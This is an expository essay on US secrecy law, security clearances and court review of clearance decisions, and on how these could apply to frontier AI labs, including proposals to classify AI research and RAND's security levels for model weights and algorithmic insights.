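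The government now seldom imposes secrecy orders on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which tabulates Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but none fell on private inventors, whom officials call "John Does". There were 25 John Doe orders in 2023 and 76 over the five years from 2020 to 2024. For fiscal 2025, a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave totals of 6,543 orders in force and 18 on private inventors, though these figures rest on the speaker's word. Even the 2024 total of new orders is tiny compared with the 600,000 applications that the office receives each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

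The Act does not apply to an inventor who never applies for a patent. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer explained why the application matters, using the example of a Navy hull paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months. He testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story".

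A frontier lab can sell access to its models while keeping its training methods as trade secrets. The Patent Office then has no application to refer to the defense agencies, so no secrecy order can follow. Officials could impose orders only on methods that a lab tried to patent, and a lab that feared an order could stop filing. The House committee described private inventors as having to choose between publishing without protection and applying for a patent at the risk of confiscation. AI companies have a third choice, since they can earn money from a method by running it on their own computers without describing it.

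### The orders of 1978

Trouble between the NSA and outside cryptographers became public in the summer of 1977, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was planning a symposium that would include papers on powerful new codes. Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the institute that it and the speakers might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, the law on selling weapons abroad. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied any attempt to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

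The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for a National Academies panel. But faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers for them, so that the universities would support the speakers if the government prosecuted them.

In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office wrote to Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason for the secrecy order and no indication of how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

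Meanwhile, Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the NSA's declassified history of the decision. Two of the agency's directorates saw no need for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that the scrambler combined "well-known, open-source techniques" and that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late to "close the door". The operations directorate disagreed, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

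Both groups of inventors protested, and the press covered the story widely. Officials withdrew the order on Davida in June 1978 and the one on Nicolai's scrambler in October, without a court ruling on either. The agency's own experts had already supplied the best argument against the Nicolai order.

Davida's case also raised the question of who could legally request the order. The same comment matches his application to a later patent, which records government rights in the invention through a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant. The House committee read the Act to mean that when an agency holds an interest in an invention, only that agency may request secrecy. Under that reading, if the match is right, the NSF would have had to request the order, not a defense agency.

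### Grants and export rules

The NSA had tried to control grants for cryptography research before the patent dispute. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund this research, but the NSF's lawyers found no legal basis for the claim. Two years later an NSF officer agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, on the understanding that the NSF would disregard unexplained objections.

Inman used this channel in the summer of 1980, when he told the NSF that two proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would probably produce results that could seriously harm national security if published. He suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF supported both proposals but required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to hold off publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's employer, the Massachusetts Institute of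 Technology (MIT), objected to this wording. MIT said it already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it negotiated different terms. The researchers could bargain over the conditions, but they had to accept some to get the money.

The agency's remaining legal tool against people who took no grants was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a State Department license to export weapons or technical data about them. The weapons list included cryptographic devices, and the definition of technical data was broad enough to cover a published paper. But in May 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they made scientists get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and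 the First Amendment*, points out that this memorandum was internal and did not bind anyone. Even so, if the NSA had threatened to enforce the rules, the government's own lawyers might have refused to defend them.

### The voluntary review

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, then convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

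The NSA proposed a law that would impose either compulsory review before publication or criminal penalties afterwards for cryptographic information whose release was likely to have a "discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought or obtained a security clearance for the work, so the agency could not show them its classified reasons, which weakened its case.

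The group's report, which the American Mathematical Society published in October 1981, recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. The NSA would consult the professional societies and name the research areas it cared about. Authors in those areas would send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return them with any requests for changes, cuts or delays, and explain its reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part, and those that did could ignore the advice.

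Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the review process by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and the agency and the authors resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Two years later, Pierce wrote that the system had failed, and he quoted the author James Bamford's remark that the people it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. Many cryptographers saw the review as censorship. A committee of the American Association of University Professors protested, and one researcher refused an NSF grant because he feared the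 NSA would control his work.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, because Wallerstein also estimated that the whole field consisted of a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. By that estimate, 46 papers is a respectable share. Some of them may have come from places like MIT that were already cooperating, in which case the review would have added little. The NSA also had doubts. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might reach other readers before the agency had finished reviewing it, and voluntary review offered no protection if an author did not submit such a paper.

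Earlier voluntary schemes had a mixed record too. Pierce describes a press censorship system in the First World War that failed because papers outside the scheme printed the information anyway, and a Commerce Department program from 1954 that businesses mostly ignored. Compliance was good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that named the kinds of military information to leave out. The war and the clear request gave editors reasons to cooperate that the cryptographers of 1981 did not have.

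The NSA also had little to withhold from a mathematician who declined. Someone like Davida could work without classified data or a government permit, and without federal money if he gave up grants. The companies that wanted centrifuge data from the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s needed its cooperation, and all four that it told to stop did so. Frontier labs are more like the centrifuge companies. A lab may want government contracts or classified warnings about foreign hackers, so officials may be able to pressure it to join a voluntary scheme, such as the 2026 arrangement for sharing models before release, without any law behind the request.

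### The 1985 directive on basic research

Cryptography was one part of a larger dispute over Soviet use of American science. In August 1982, federal departments threatened to enforce arms export rules to get more than 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego. The same year, the National Academies panel for which Wallerstein wrote concluded that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of this.

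President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this view on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines such research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unlike proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

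Reagan's policy was that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that agencies should use classification if national security required control. Before awarding a grant, an agency had to decide whether the project needed classifying, and it had to review its grants periodically afterwards. It could not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

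That exception is large because it covers export control laws and the Invention Secrecy Act, which are both statutes. The abstract of *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a loophole in the directive soon after Reagan signed it. Officials could still invoke export control laws against unclassified research. The Defense Department has nonetheless stood by the main principle. In a 2010 memorandum quoted by Secrecy News, Under Secretary Ashton Carter wrote that where national security requires control, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism".

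MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* reports that a strategy released in August 2026 calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects. Vetting a proposal is different from restricting what a scientist may publish, so the strategy need not conflict with the directive, but it gives agencies more opportunities to refuse funding to people they distrust.

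The directive offers a frontier lab little protection. A lab funds most of its work itself, and the definition excludes proprietary research, such as the training methods a lab hides from competitors. A lab could invoke the policy only for federally funded work that it would normally publish. For everything else, it would have to rely on the ownership condition in the presidential order.

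## How clearances bind staff and companies and why courts seldom intervene, 1953 to 2024

The ownership condition protects a lab's private research but offers little protection to people and companies that have agreed to the government's terms. An employee who accepts a clearance signs an agreement that lasts for life. A company that accepts a classified contract must let the government inspect it and investigate its senior managers. The government can revoke the clearance or end the contract, and since 1988 courts have mostly refused to review whether it had a good reason.

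### What a cleared employee accepts

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. Their employer must first decide that they need classified information to perform a classified contract, and a government agency then investigates them and decides whether to grant the clearance. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which applies to every company that receives classified information from the executive branch. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) enforces the rules for defense work.

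The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. A company security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else, so a lab may not search the forms for researchers with money troubles. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

Officials judge the results against thirteen guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that can count in the applicant's favor, such as a plan to repay a debt. President Bill Clinton's 1995 order on access, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Lee v.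 Garland* (2024), requires officials to resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security, so close cases go against the applicant.

Foreign citizens can rarely get access to classified information. An agency may give one a limited authorization if a specific contract urgently requires the person's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization does not cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence. An AI researcher from abroad might therefore meet the skills test and still be barred from the intelligence reports on foreign hackers that a lab would most want its staff to read.

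Agencies continue to check people after granting them clearances. They used to reinvestigate people every several years, but they now rely heavily on automated record checks, known as continuous vetting. DCSA is also bringing AI into background checks. A DCSA official said the agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

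*DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that cleared contractor staff must also tell the government about anything that might affect their eligibility, including foreign contacts and foreign travel. Their employer must report "adverse information" about them, meaning anything that casts doubt on their character or their ability to keep secrets. The company may not pass on rumors, but it must report even on people who have since left. Courts have protected companies from defamation suits over these reports. A lab with cleared staff would therefore regularly give the government information about its own employees.

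The standard nondisclosure agreement binds signers for life unless the government releases them in writing, and it assigns to the government any money earned from a forbidden disclosure. Someone who refuses to sign gets no access to classified information, and the company must report the refusal.

People with access to the most closely held intelligence also agree to submit their writing for review before publication. The leading case on this duty is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without asking. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over his profits because he had broken his promise, and it did so without hearing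 oral argument.

The standard nondisclosure agreement does not impose this general duty, although signers must check with an official when they are unsure whether something is classified. A lab scientist who reads an occasional Secret briefing could therefore keep publishing unrelated papers. A scientist who joined an intelligence project would have to submit papers and talks that touched on it for review, and could lose the income from them by skipping the review, even if they contained no secrets.

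### Lawful channels for a cleared whistleblower

A cleared employee can report wrongdoing only to certain people. Contractor staff can call federal agency hotlines. A separate law protects employees of defense contractors who report serious waste, abuse of authority, lawbreaking or a danger to public safety connected with a contract. They may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the responsible contract officials, the Justice Department or a company manager whose job includes investigating misconduct. The law does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

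A 1998 law gives intelligence agency employees and contractors another route. They can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. If it doesn't, the employee or contractor can still approach the committees, but must first give notice and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

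None of these laws allows anyone to give classified information to a person the government has not authorized to receive it. Suppose a lab engineer sees a model behave dangerously in a classified test and thinks officials are ignoring the result. The engineer could tell an inspector general or a cleared manager, but not the lab's uncleared directors, its outside safety advisers or a journalist.

In 2012 President Obama forbade officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and Congress passed a similar ban in 2014. A person who suspects retaliation can complain within the agency and to inspectors general. But the 2014 law gives no right to sue over the merits of the clearance decision, so the executive branch has the final say.

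### What a company accepts

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must need classified information for a contract or bid. The company must also be organized under American law, have a record of honest dealing, and not be under too much foreign influence. Finally, it must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security "in the judgment of" the agency that oversees it.

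Three company officials must hold clearances at the same level as the facility: the head of security, the head of the program for catching insiders who might leak or steal secrets, and the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the facility. At a lab that did classified work in its main offices, the senior management official would probably be the chief executive. The overseeing agency decides whether other powerful people, such as directors and major shareholders, also need clearances. It can instead let the board formally exclude them if the board certifies that they will not see classified information and cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

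A lab might try to limit these demands by putting its government work in a subsidiary. The rules treat parent and subsidiary separately, but the agency may decide that the parent also needs a clearance, at the same level or higher.

Agencies set out what is secret in a document attached to the contract, called a contract security classification specification. The Department of Defense uses form DD 254 for this, and its *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* apply the form to contracts that require access to classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, the document must name the specific elements of the work that need protection, and the contractor must comply with all of it. The contracting agency alone decides what the guidance contains, and a related section of the Code has the agency revise it as security requirements change during the contract. A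 lab could sign a contract in which a technique was unclassified and learn a year later that work on it under the contract had become Secret.

The company can object by first asking the agency to fix the problem and then filing a written challenge. If it gets no response within 120 days, it can appeal to the same backlogged interagency panel that hears other classification disputes. Until someone decides, it must protect the information at the higher of the current and proposed levels. The government is not allowed to punish a company for a challenge, but a delay that seems minor to an official can be serious for a company in a fast-moving field.

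Under the classification rules, an agency can classify information that a contractor develops outside its classified work only if the information meets the presidential order's ownership condition and incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. An algorithm that a lab's uncleared researchers devised on their own would meet neither condition. These rules do not affect the Energy Department's separate power over privately created Restricted Data.

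The agency inspects each cleared company regularly and can arrive unannounced. It can examine "all areas and receptacles" under the company's control, interview employees in private, and ask for the personnel and security files of anyone under investigation. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result in writing. Many of these powers concern the protection of classified information, so an inspector has no general authority to study a lab's commercial models. But where classified and commercial work share a building, an inspector could still learn a good deal about the commercial work.

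If a foreign shareholder could influence the company, the Code of Federal Regulations also lets the agency demand measures ranging from a board resolution to a voting trust, in which American citizens approved by the government take over the foreign owner's voting rights. The agency can impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it thinks necessary to protect classified information. A lab that had raised money from a foreign state's investment fund might have to renegotiate its governance before it could get a facility clearance.

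The government can withdraw a company's facility clearance in three ways. It can invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from bidding on or winning new classified contracts, although existing work can continue if the contracting agency agrees. It can revoke the clearance if the company cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the rules. It can also terminate the clearance administratively, with no finding of fault required, once the company no longer needs classified information. After a revocation or termination, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The section on facility clearances does not provide for a hearing before any of these steps, whereas an individual employee usually gets one.

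One employee's loss of clearance can also endanger the company's. The three required officials must keep their eligibility, so if the government revoked the senior manager's clearance, the company would have to replace that person in the role or risk losing its facility clearance. The rules allow a new senior manager to be temporarily excluded while the government investigates them, provided that a cleared colleague takes over the security duties, but they do not allow this for the two security officials. For a lab led by a founder who also controls it, having to replace the founder may be the strongest pressure that the clearance rules make possible.

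A lab that wanted only warnings about threats could avoid most of these obligations. According to the rules on FindLaw, the Secretary of Homeland Security can grant security clearances to people in certain private companies and share classified information with them to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, even if the company has not won a classified contract. This arrangement gives the government less power over the company, but officials still choose who receives the warnings.

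### How a person loses access

The process usually begins when officials learn of a concern through an automated check, a company's report or the employee's own disclosure. The agency can suspend the person's eligibility while it investigates. If it does, it notifies the company, which must immediately cut off the employee's access wherever they work, before any hearing. The section on employee eligibility sets no limit on how long a suspension may last.

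If the Defense Department intends to revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it sends the employee a statement of reasons, which lists the allegations under the relevant guidelines. The employee has 20 days to answer each allegation in writing and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. At the hearing, a government lawyer presents evidence on the disputed facts, and the employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The employee must then persuade the judge that access is clearly consistent with national security.

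Either side can appeal within 15 days to a board of administrative judges. The board looks for legal errors and unsupported findings, and accepts no new evidence. An employee who loses cannot reapply for one year from the first decision against them, and then needs an employer willing to sponsor a new application. Other agencies have their own procedures, and a department head can skip the hearing by personally determining that holding one would endanger national security.

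New lab staff would often have less protection than this. Agencies can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while an investigation continues, and can withdraw it if damaging information turns up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the withdrawal is not a revocation and the person may not appeal it.

Dismissing an employee over a clearance can take years. In the case that led to *Lee v. Garland*, the FBI hired Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, in 2003. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third test in 2018 and then ruled against him. The FBI then dismissed him, about four years after the second test.

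When the government revokes an employee's clearance, the rules for contractors require the company to end the employee's access to classified information, but not to fire them. An AI lab has plenty of unclassified work and could move a researcher to it. A defense contractor with only classified projects would in practice have to let the employee go.

### Oppenheimer and Greene

The best-known revocation involved a government adviser, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges concerned his past ties to Communists and his opposition to a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters, so Oppenheimer went through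 parts of the hearing without counsel.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, 4 to 1, on June 29, a day before his consulting contract would have expired. The decision ended his influence over nuclear policy, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research center that did not depend on his clearance. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

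William Greene was vice president and general manager of a company that made flight simulators and other equipment for the Navy. Officials had withdrawn his clearance once over alleged Communist associations, and a review board had restored it. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy told the company to keep him away from classified work. Greene had to leave the company and could not find another job in aeronautics. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 as a draftsman. At his hearings the government relied on statements from people whom neither he nor the hearing boards ever saw.

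In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. It held that neither the president nor Congress had clearly authorized a procedure that could deprive a man of his profession without letting him question his accusers, and that the Defense Department could not adopt one on its own. The Court did not hold that the Constitution gave him a right to question them. In February 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees written reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing and, with exceptions, the right to cross-examine. The current company rules still cite that order as one of their foundations.

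The ruling left a president free to authorize harsher procedures openly. In 1961 the Court declined to extend the ruling's protection to Rachel Brawner, a short-order cook. It held in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* that the Navy could bar her from a weapons plant on security grounds without a hearing, partly because she could still cook elsewhere.

### *Egan* and *Webster*

Thomas Egan began work in November 1981 as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired Trident submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. His job required a clearance, and he could not board a submarine until the investigation ended. In February 1983 the Navy told him that it intended to deny him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had served his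 sentences, had misunderstood the form and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy responded that his clearance was "denied/revoked effective today", as quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Egan v. Department of the Navy* (1986). Every job on the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him in July, before his appeal within the department had ended.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that reviews the dismissal of federal employees. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 3, that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny him a clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that the president's power to control access to secrets comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. The civil service law also did not let the board review clearance denials.

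The board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether it had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to a job that needed no clearance. Blackmun stressed that Egan had received reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to respond and an appeal, and had stayed on full pay until his removal. Lab employees would lack some of this protection, because the board does not hear appeals from private companies' staff.

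A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court seemed more open to judicial review. The CIA had dismissed an employee after he told it that he was gay. The law let the agency's director fire any employee when he thought it advisable in the interests of the United States, and the Court held that this barred most challenges. But it allowed constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly forbidden them and closing the courts to them would raise a "serious constitutional question".

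For decades, lower courts disagreed about which ruling governed claims that officials had revoked a clearance unconstitutionally. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, reports that some courts claimed a power to review such cases, while the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many of them, had never agreed to review one. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes how a man named Hegab, who had sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2011, asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The Court did not take the case.

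### *Lee v. Garland*

In October 2024, the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to hear Lee's claims that the FBI had revoked his clearance because of his race and national origin, and in retaliation for talking to journalists about its polygraph practices. Lee said examiners had questioned him about his exposure to dialects of Chinese. Because the lower court had dismissed the case at an early stage, the judges had to assume his account was true when they ruled.

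Judge Gregory Katsas based the ruling on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some issues entirely to the elected branches. He reasoned that the Constitution assigns clearance decisions to the president as head of the executive branch and commander in chief, and that judges have no workable standard for reviewing those decisions. A discrimination claim depends on the official's motive, which a judge cannot assess without deciding whether the official's security concerns were sound. Katsas distinguished *Webster* because it involved a firing power created by Congress, not the president's own power over secrets.

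The opinion left an opening by barring these claims "where Congress has not restricted" the president's power. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, this rule is narrower than the court's sweeping language suggests and lets Congress limit the power if it does so clearly. Katsas also wrote that Congress had not tried to restrict clearance decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the 2014 ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, which restricts those decisions but does not let people contest their merits in court.

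*Lee* binds only the federal courts in Washington. Elsewhere, in the Seventh Circuit's *Shiba v. Mullin* (2026), Shiba's application for an immigration agency job had stalled during his background check, and he alleged retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), the court ruled against him but described *Egan* as a "nonjurisdictional limit". This means the rule restricts what a court may decide without removing its power to hear the case. The difference could matter if the government forgot to raise the rule.

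### What a court may still review

Courts can examine how officials gather information. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit heard federal employees' challenge to questions about drug use and mental health, although it ruled against them. Having to answer a question that violates someone's rights is an injury whatever happens to the clearance. After *Lee*, a judge in *Gebert*, a suit against the State Department, let the plaintiff pursue a First Amendment challenge to the interview process but not to the revocation, according to National Security Law Firm, which represents him. Winning such a case can stop the questions but won't necessarily restore the clearance.

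In 2012 the D.C. Circuit also allowed discrimination claims against officials who report a colleague to the security office, as long as the colleague shows that the officials knew the information was false. This would not cover the security officials who make the clearance decision.

Some appeals courts will review whether an agency followed its own written procedures, and can order it to do so. *Greene* still supports a similar argument, that an official used a procedure nobody authorized. A successful challenge would normally lead to a new decision by the same agency. People contesting cuts to a manuscript are in a better position, because courts will examine whether the passages an agency wants to remove are really classified, though they give weight to a detailed explanation from the agency.

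These rulings mostly concern government employees, and *Egan* refers to the power to decide who can "occupy a position in the Executive Branch", which lab staff do not. Courts are still unlikely to review clearance decisions about lab staff. In 1994 another appeals court applied *Egan* to a Boeing employee whom the Air Force had refused unescorted access to its project for building new presidential aircraft. If judges cannot review whether a civil servant deserves access to a secret, they have no obvious reason to review whether an engineer at a private company does.

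### The arguments over deference

The main argument for leaving clearance decisions to the executive is that they are predictions. Blackmun wrote that officials must guess whether someone might give up secrets under pressure, and that they may properly worry about things that are not the person's fault, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Courts usually decide whether the evidence shows that something happened, but clearance officials may be judging the risk of something that hasn't happened yet. A wrong approval can expose a whole program, while a wrong refusal deprives one person of a job, and Blackmun thought that officials should err on the side of refusal. A judge who demanded ordinary proof would push them toward approval.

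Litigation could also expose secrets. The government's doubts about an employee may rest on an informant or an intercepted message, and it might have to choose between revealing that source and restoring access to someone it distrusts. If a lab engineer were working for a foreign intelligence service, few people would want a lawsuit to delay the revocation of the engineer's clearance.

Critics answer that courts have read *Egan* too broadly. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, argued that the case was about what Congress meant in a civil service law, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed presidential power. The *Yale Law Journal* essay makes the same point. White's dissent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* saw no need to "rewrite the civil service statutes in the name of national security", because those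 statutes already offered a way to protect secrets while giving employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

Secrecy is also a weaker objection to judicial review than it looks. Judges handle classified evidence in criminal trials under a 1980 law, and administrative judges in the Defense Department regularly review the merits of contractors' clearances. The administrative judges work for the executive branch, so their reviews don't conflict with the constitutional argument for deferring to it, but the reviews do show that people outside the security office can weigh the evidence sensibly.

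The hardest cases involve motive. Officials probably know more than a judge about whether relatives abroad make an engineer vulnerable. But whether they revoked the clearance because the engineer criticized them is the kind of question courts routinely answer in other employment disputes. *Lee* treats the two questions alike, on the theory that a judge cannot examine the second without reopening the first. That is often true when officials have mixed reasons, but it is much less convincing when an official publicly announces the improper reason. The government has since relied on *Lee* in exactly that setting. *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, from the advocacy group The Steady State, criticizes the government's use of the ruling to defend presidential orders that suspended clearances.

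## Proposals to classify AI research and clear lab staff, 2023 to 2025

The clearance rules give the government no say over whom a frontier lab hires or what the lab tells its staff if the lab does no classified work. Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers, and then Congress, considered bringing the labs closer to the clearance system because they feared that China and other states would steal the labs' work. Their proposals ranged from help with background checks to AI projects in secure government facilities, and only some would have required the government to classify anything.

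### Aschenbrenner's case for cleared researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for classifying AI research in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work, within three or four years. He argued that their secrets would then deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a B-21 bomber, but that the labs guarded them the way an ordinary startup would.

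He worried about the theft of both model weights and algorithmic insights. Stolen weights would matter most once models could do AI research themselves, because a rival could immediately put copies to work. Stolen insights already mattered because, by his estimate, better algorithms tripled the effective computing power of the same chips every year. A few years of leaked research could therefore be worth a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. He roughly estimated that American export controls on chips only tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs, so leaks could easily cancel the effect of the controls.

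Aschenbrenner believed private companies could stop ordinary industrial spies but not a determined state. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI after a private crash program on security, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought getting the risk below ten percent would take something close to a government project.

He listed what such a project might involve. All research staff would work in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, sealed rooms for handling closely held intelligence. They would hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. The NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in.

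Aschenbrenner's plan needs a classification law or something close to it, because agencies clear people only for access to classified information, but he did not draft one. He also wanted to use the government's power to threaten leakers with prison. Prosecutors can already charge people who steal trade secrets, as they did in 2024 with a Google engineer who, according to the indictment, pasted source files into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. But trade secret law is much harder to use against a researcher who talks too freely at a party, which Aschenbrenner said happened regularly in San Francisco.

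His main historical example is the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940 and German scientists got wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy and had to press Enrico Fermi, who lost his temper at the idea before reluctantly agreeing. The episode is good evidence that withholding one result can matter, but it does little to show that the state must impose secrecy, because the scientists persuaded each other to withhold the measurement years before Congress passed an atomic energy law.

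Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security would slow American labs. He argued that a lab that accepted a 10 percent slowdown alone would fall behind its competitors, so no lab would volunteer. The country would still gain if every lab accepted it, because keeping a lead at 90 percent of full speed is better than having no lead. He added that the government would eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that tightening security gradually would be less painful for labs. This argument depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which was only an illustration. Sealed rooms and strict compartments could slow research far more.

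China can also catch up without theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly about a tenth of the computing power and budget, which they attribute at least partly to DeepSeek's own algorithmic advances. The comparison is rough, since the company's published cost left out earlier research and analysts put its total spending on hardware far higher. The case supports Aschenbrenner's view that algorithms can make up for scarce chips. It also suggests that secrecy would give the United States less time than he hoped, because capable foreign researchers can find new methods themselves.

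### What RAND's highest security level requires

Aschenbrenner referred readers who wanted details to RAND's work on securing model weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published an interim version in 2023 and the final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. They defined five security levels by the attacks each should stop, from amateur attempts at level 1 to the most important operations of the most capable states at level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same scale for algorithmic insights. A lab can aim, for example, for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

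The weights report required labs to keep weights on servers and off laptops from level 2 onward, but a lab cannot do the same with a training method that researchers carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which also apply to weights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and careless employees as serious risks regardless of the attacker's resources, so the higher levels put heavy demands on staff.

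| Level for insights | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specific to insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Security training, exit procedures, informal need to know |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Background screening, monitoring of behavior, spot checks, separate nondisclosure agreements for each compartment |
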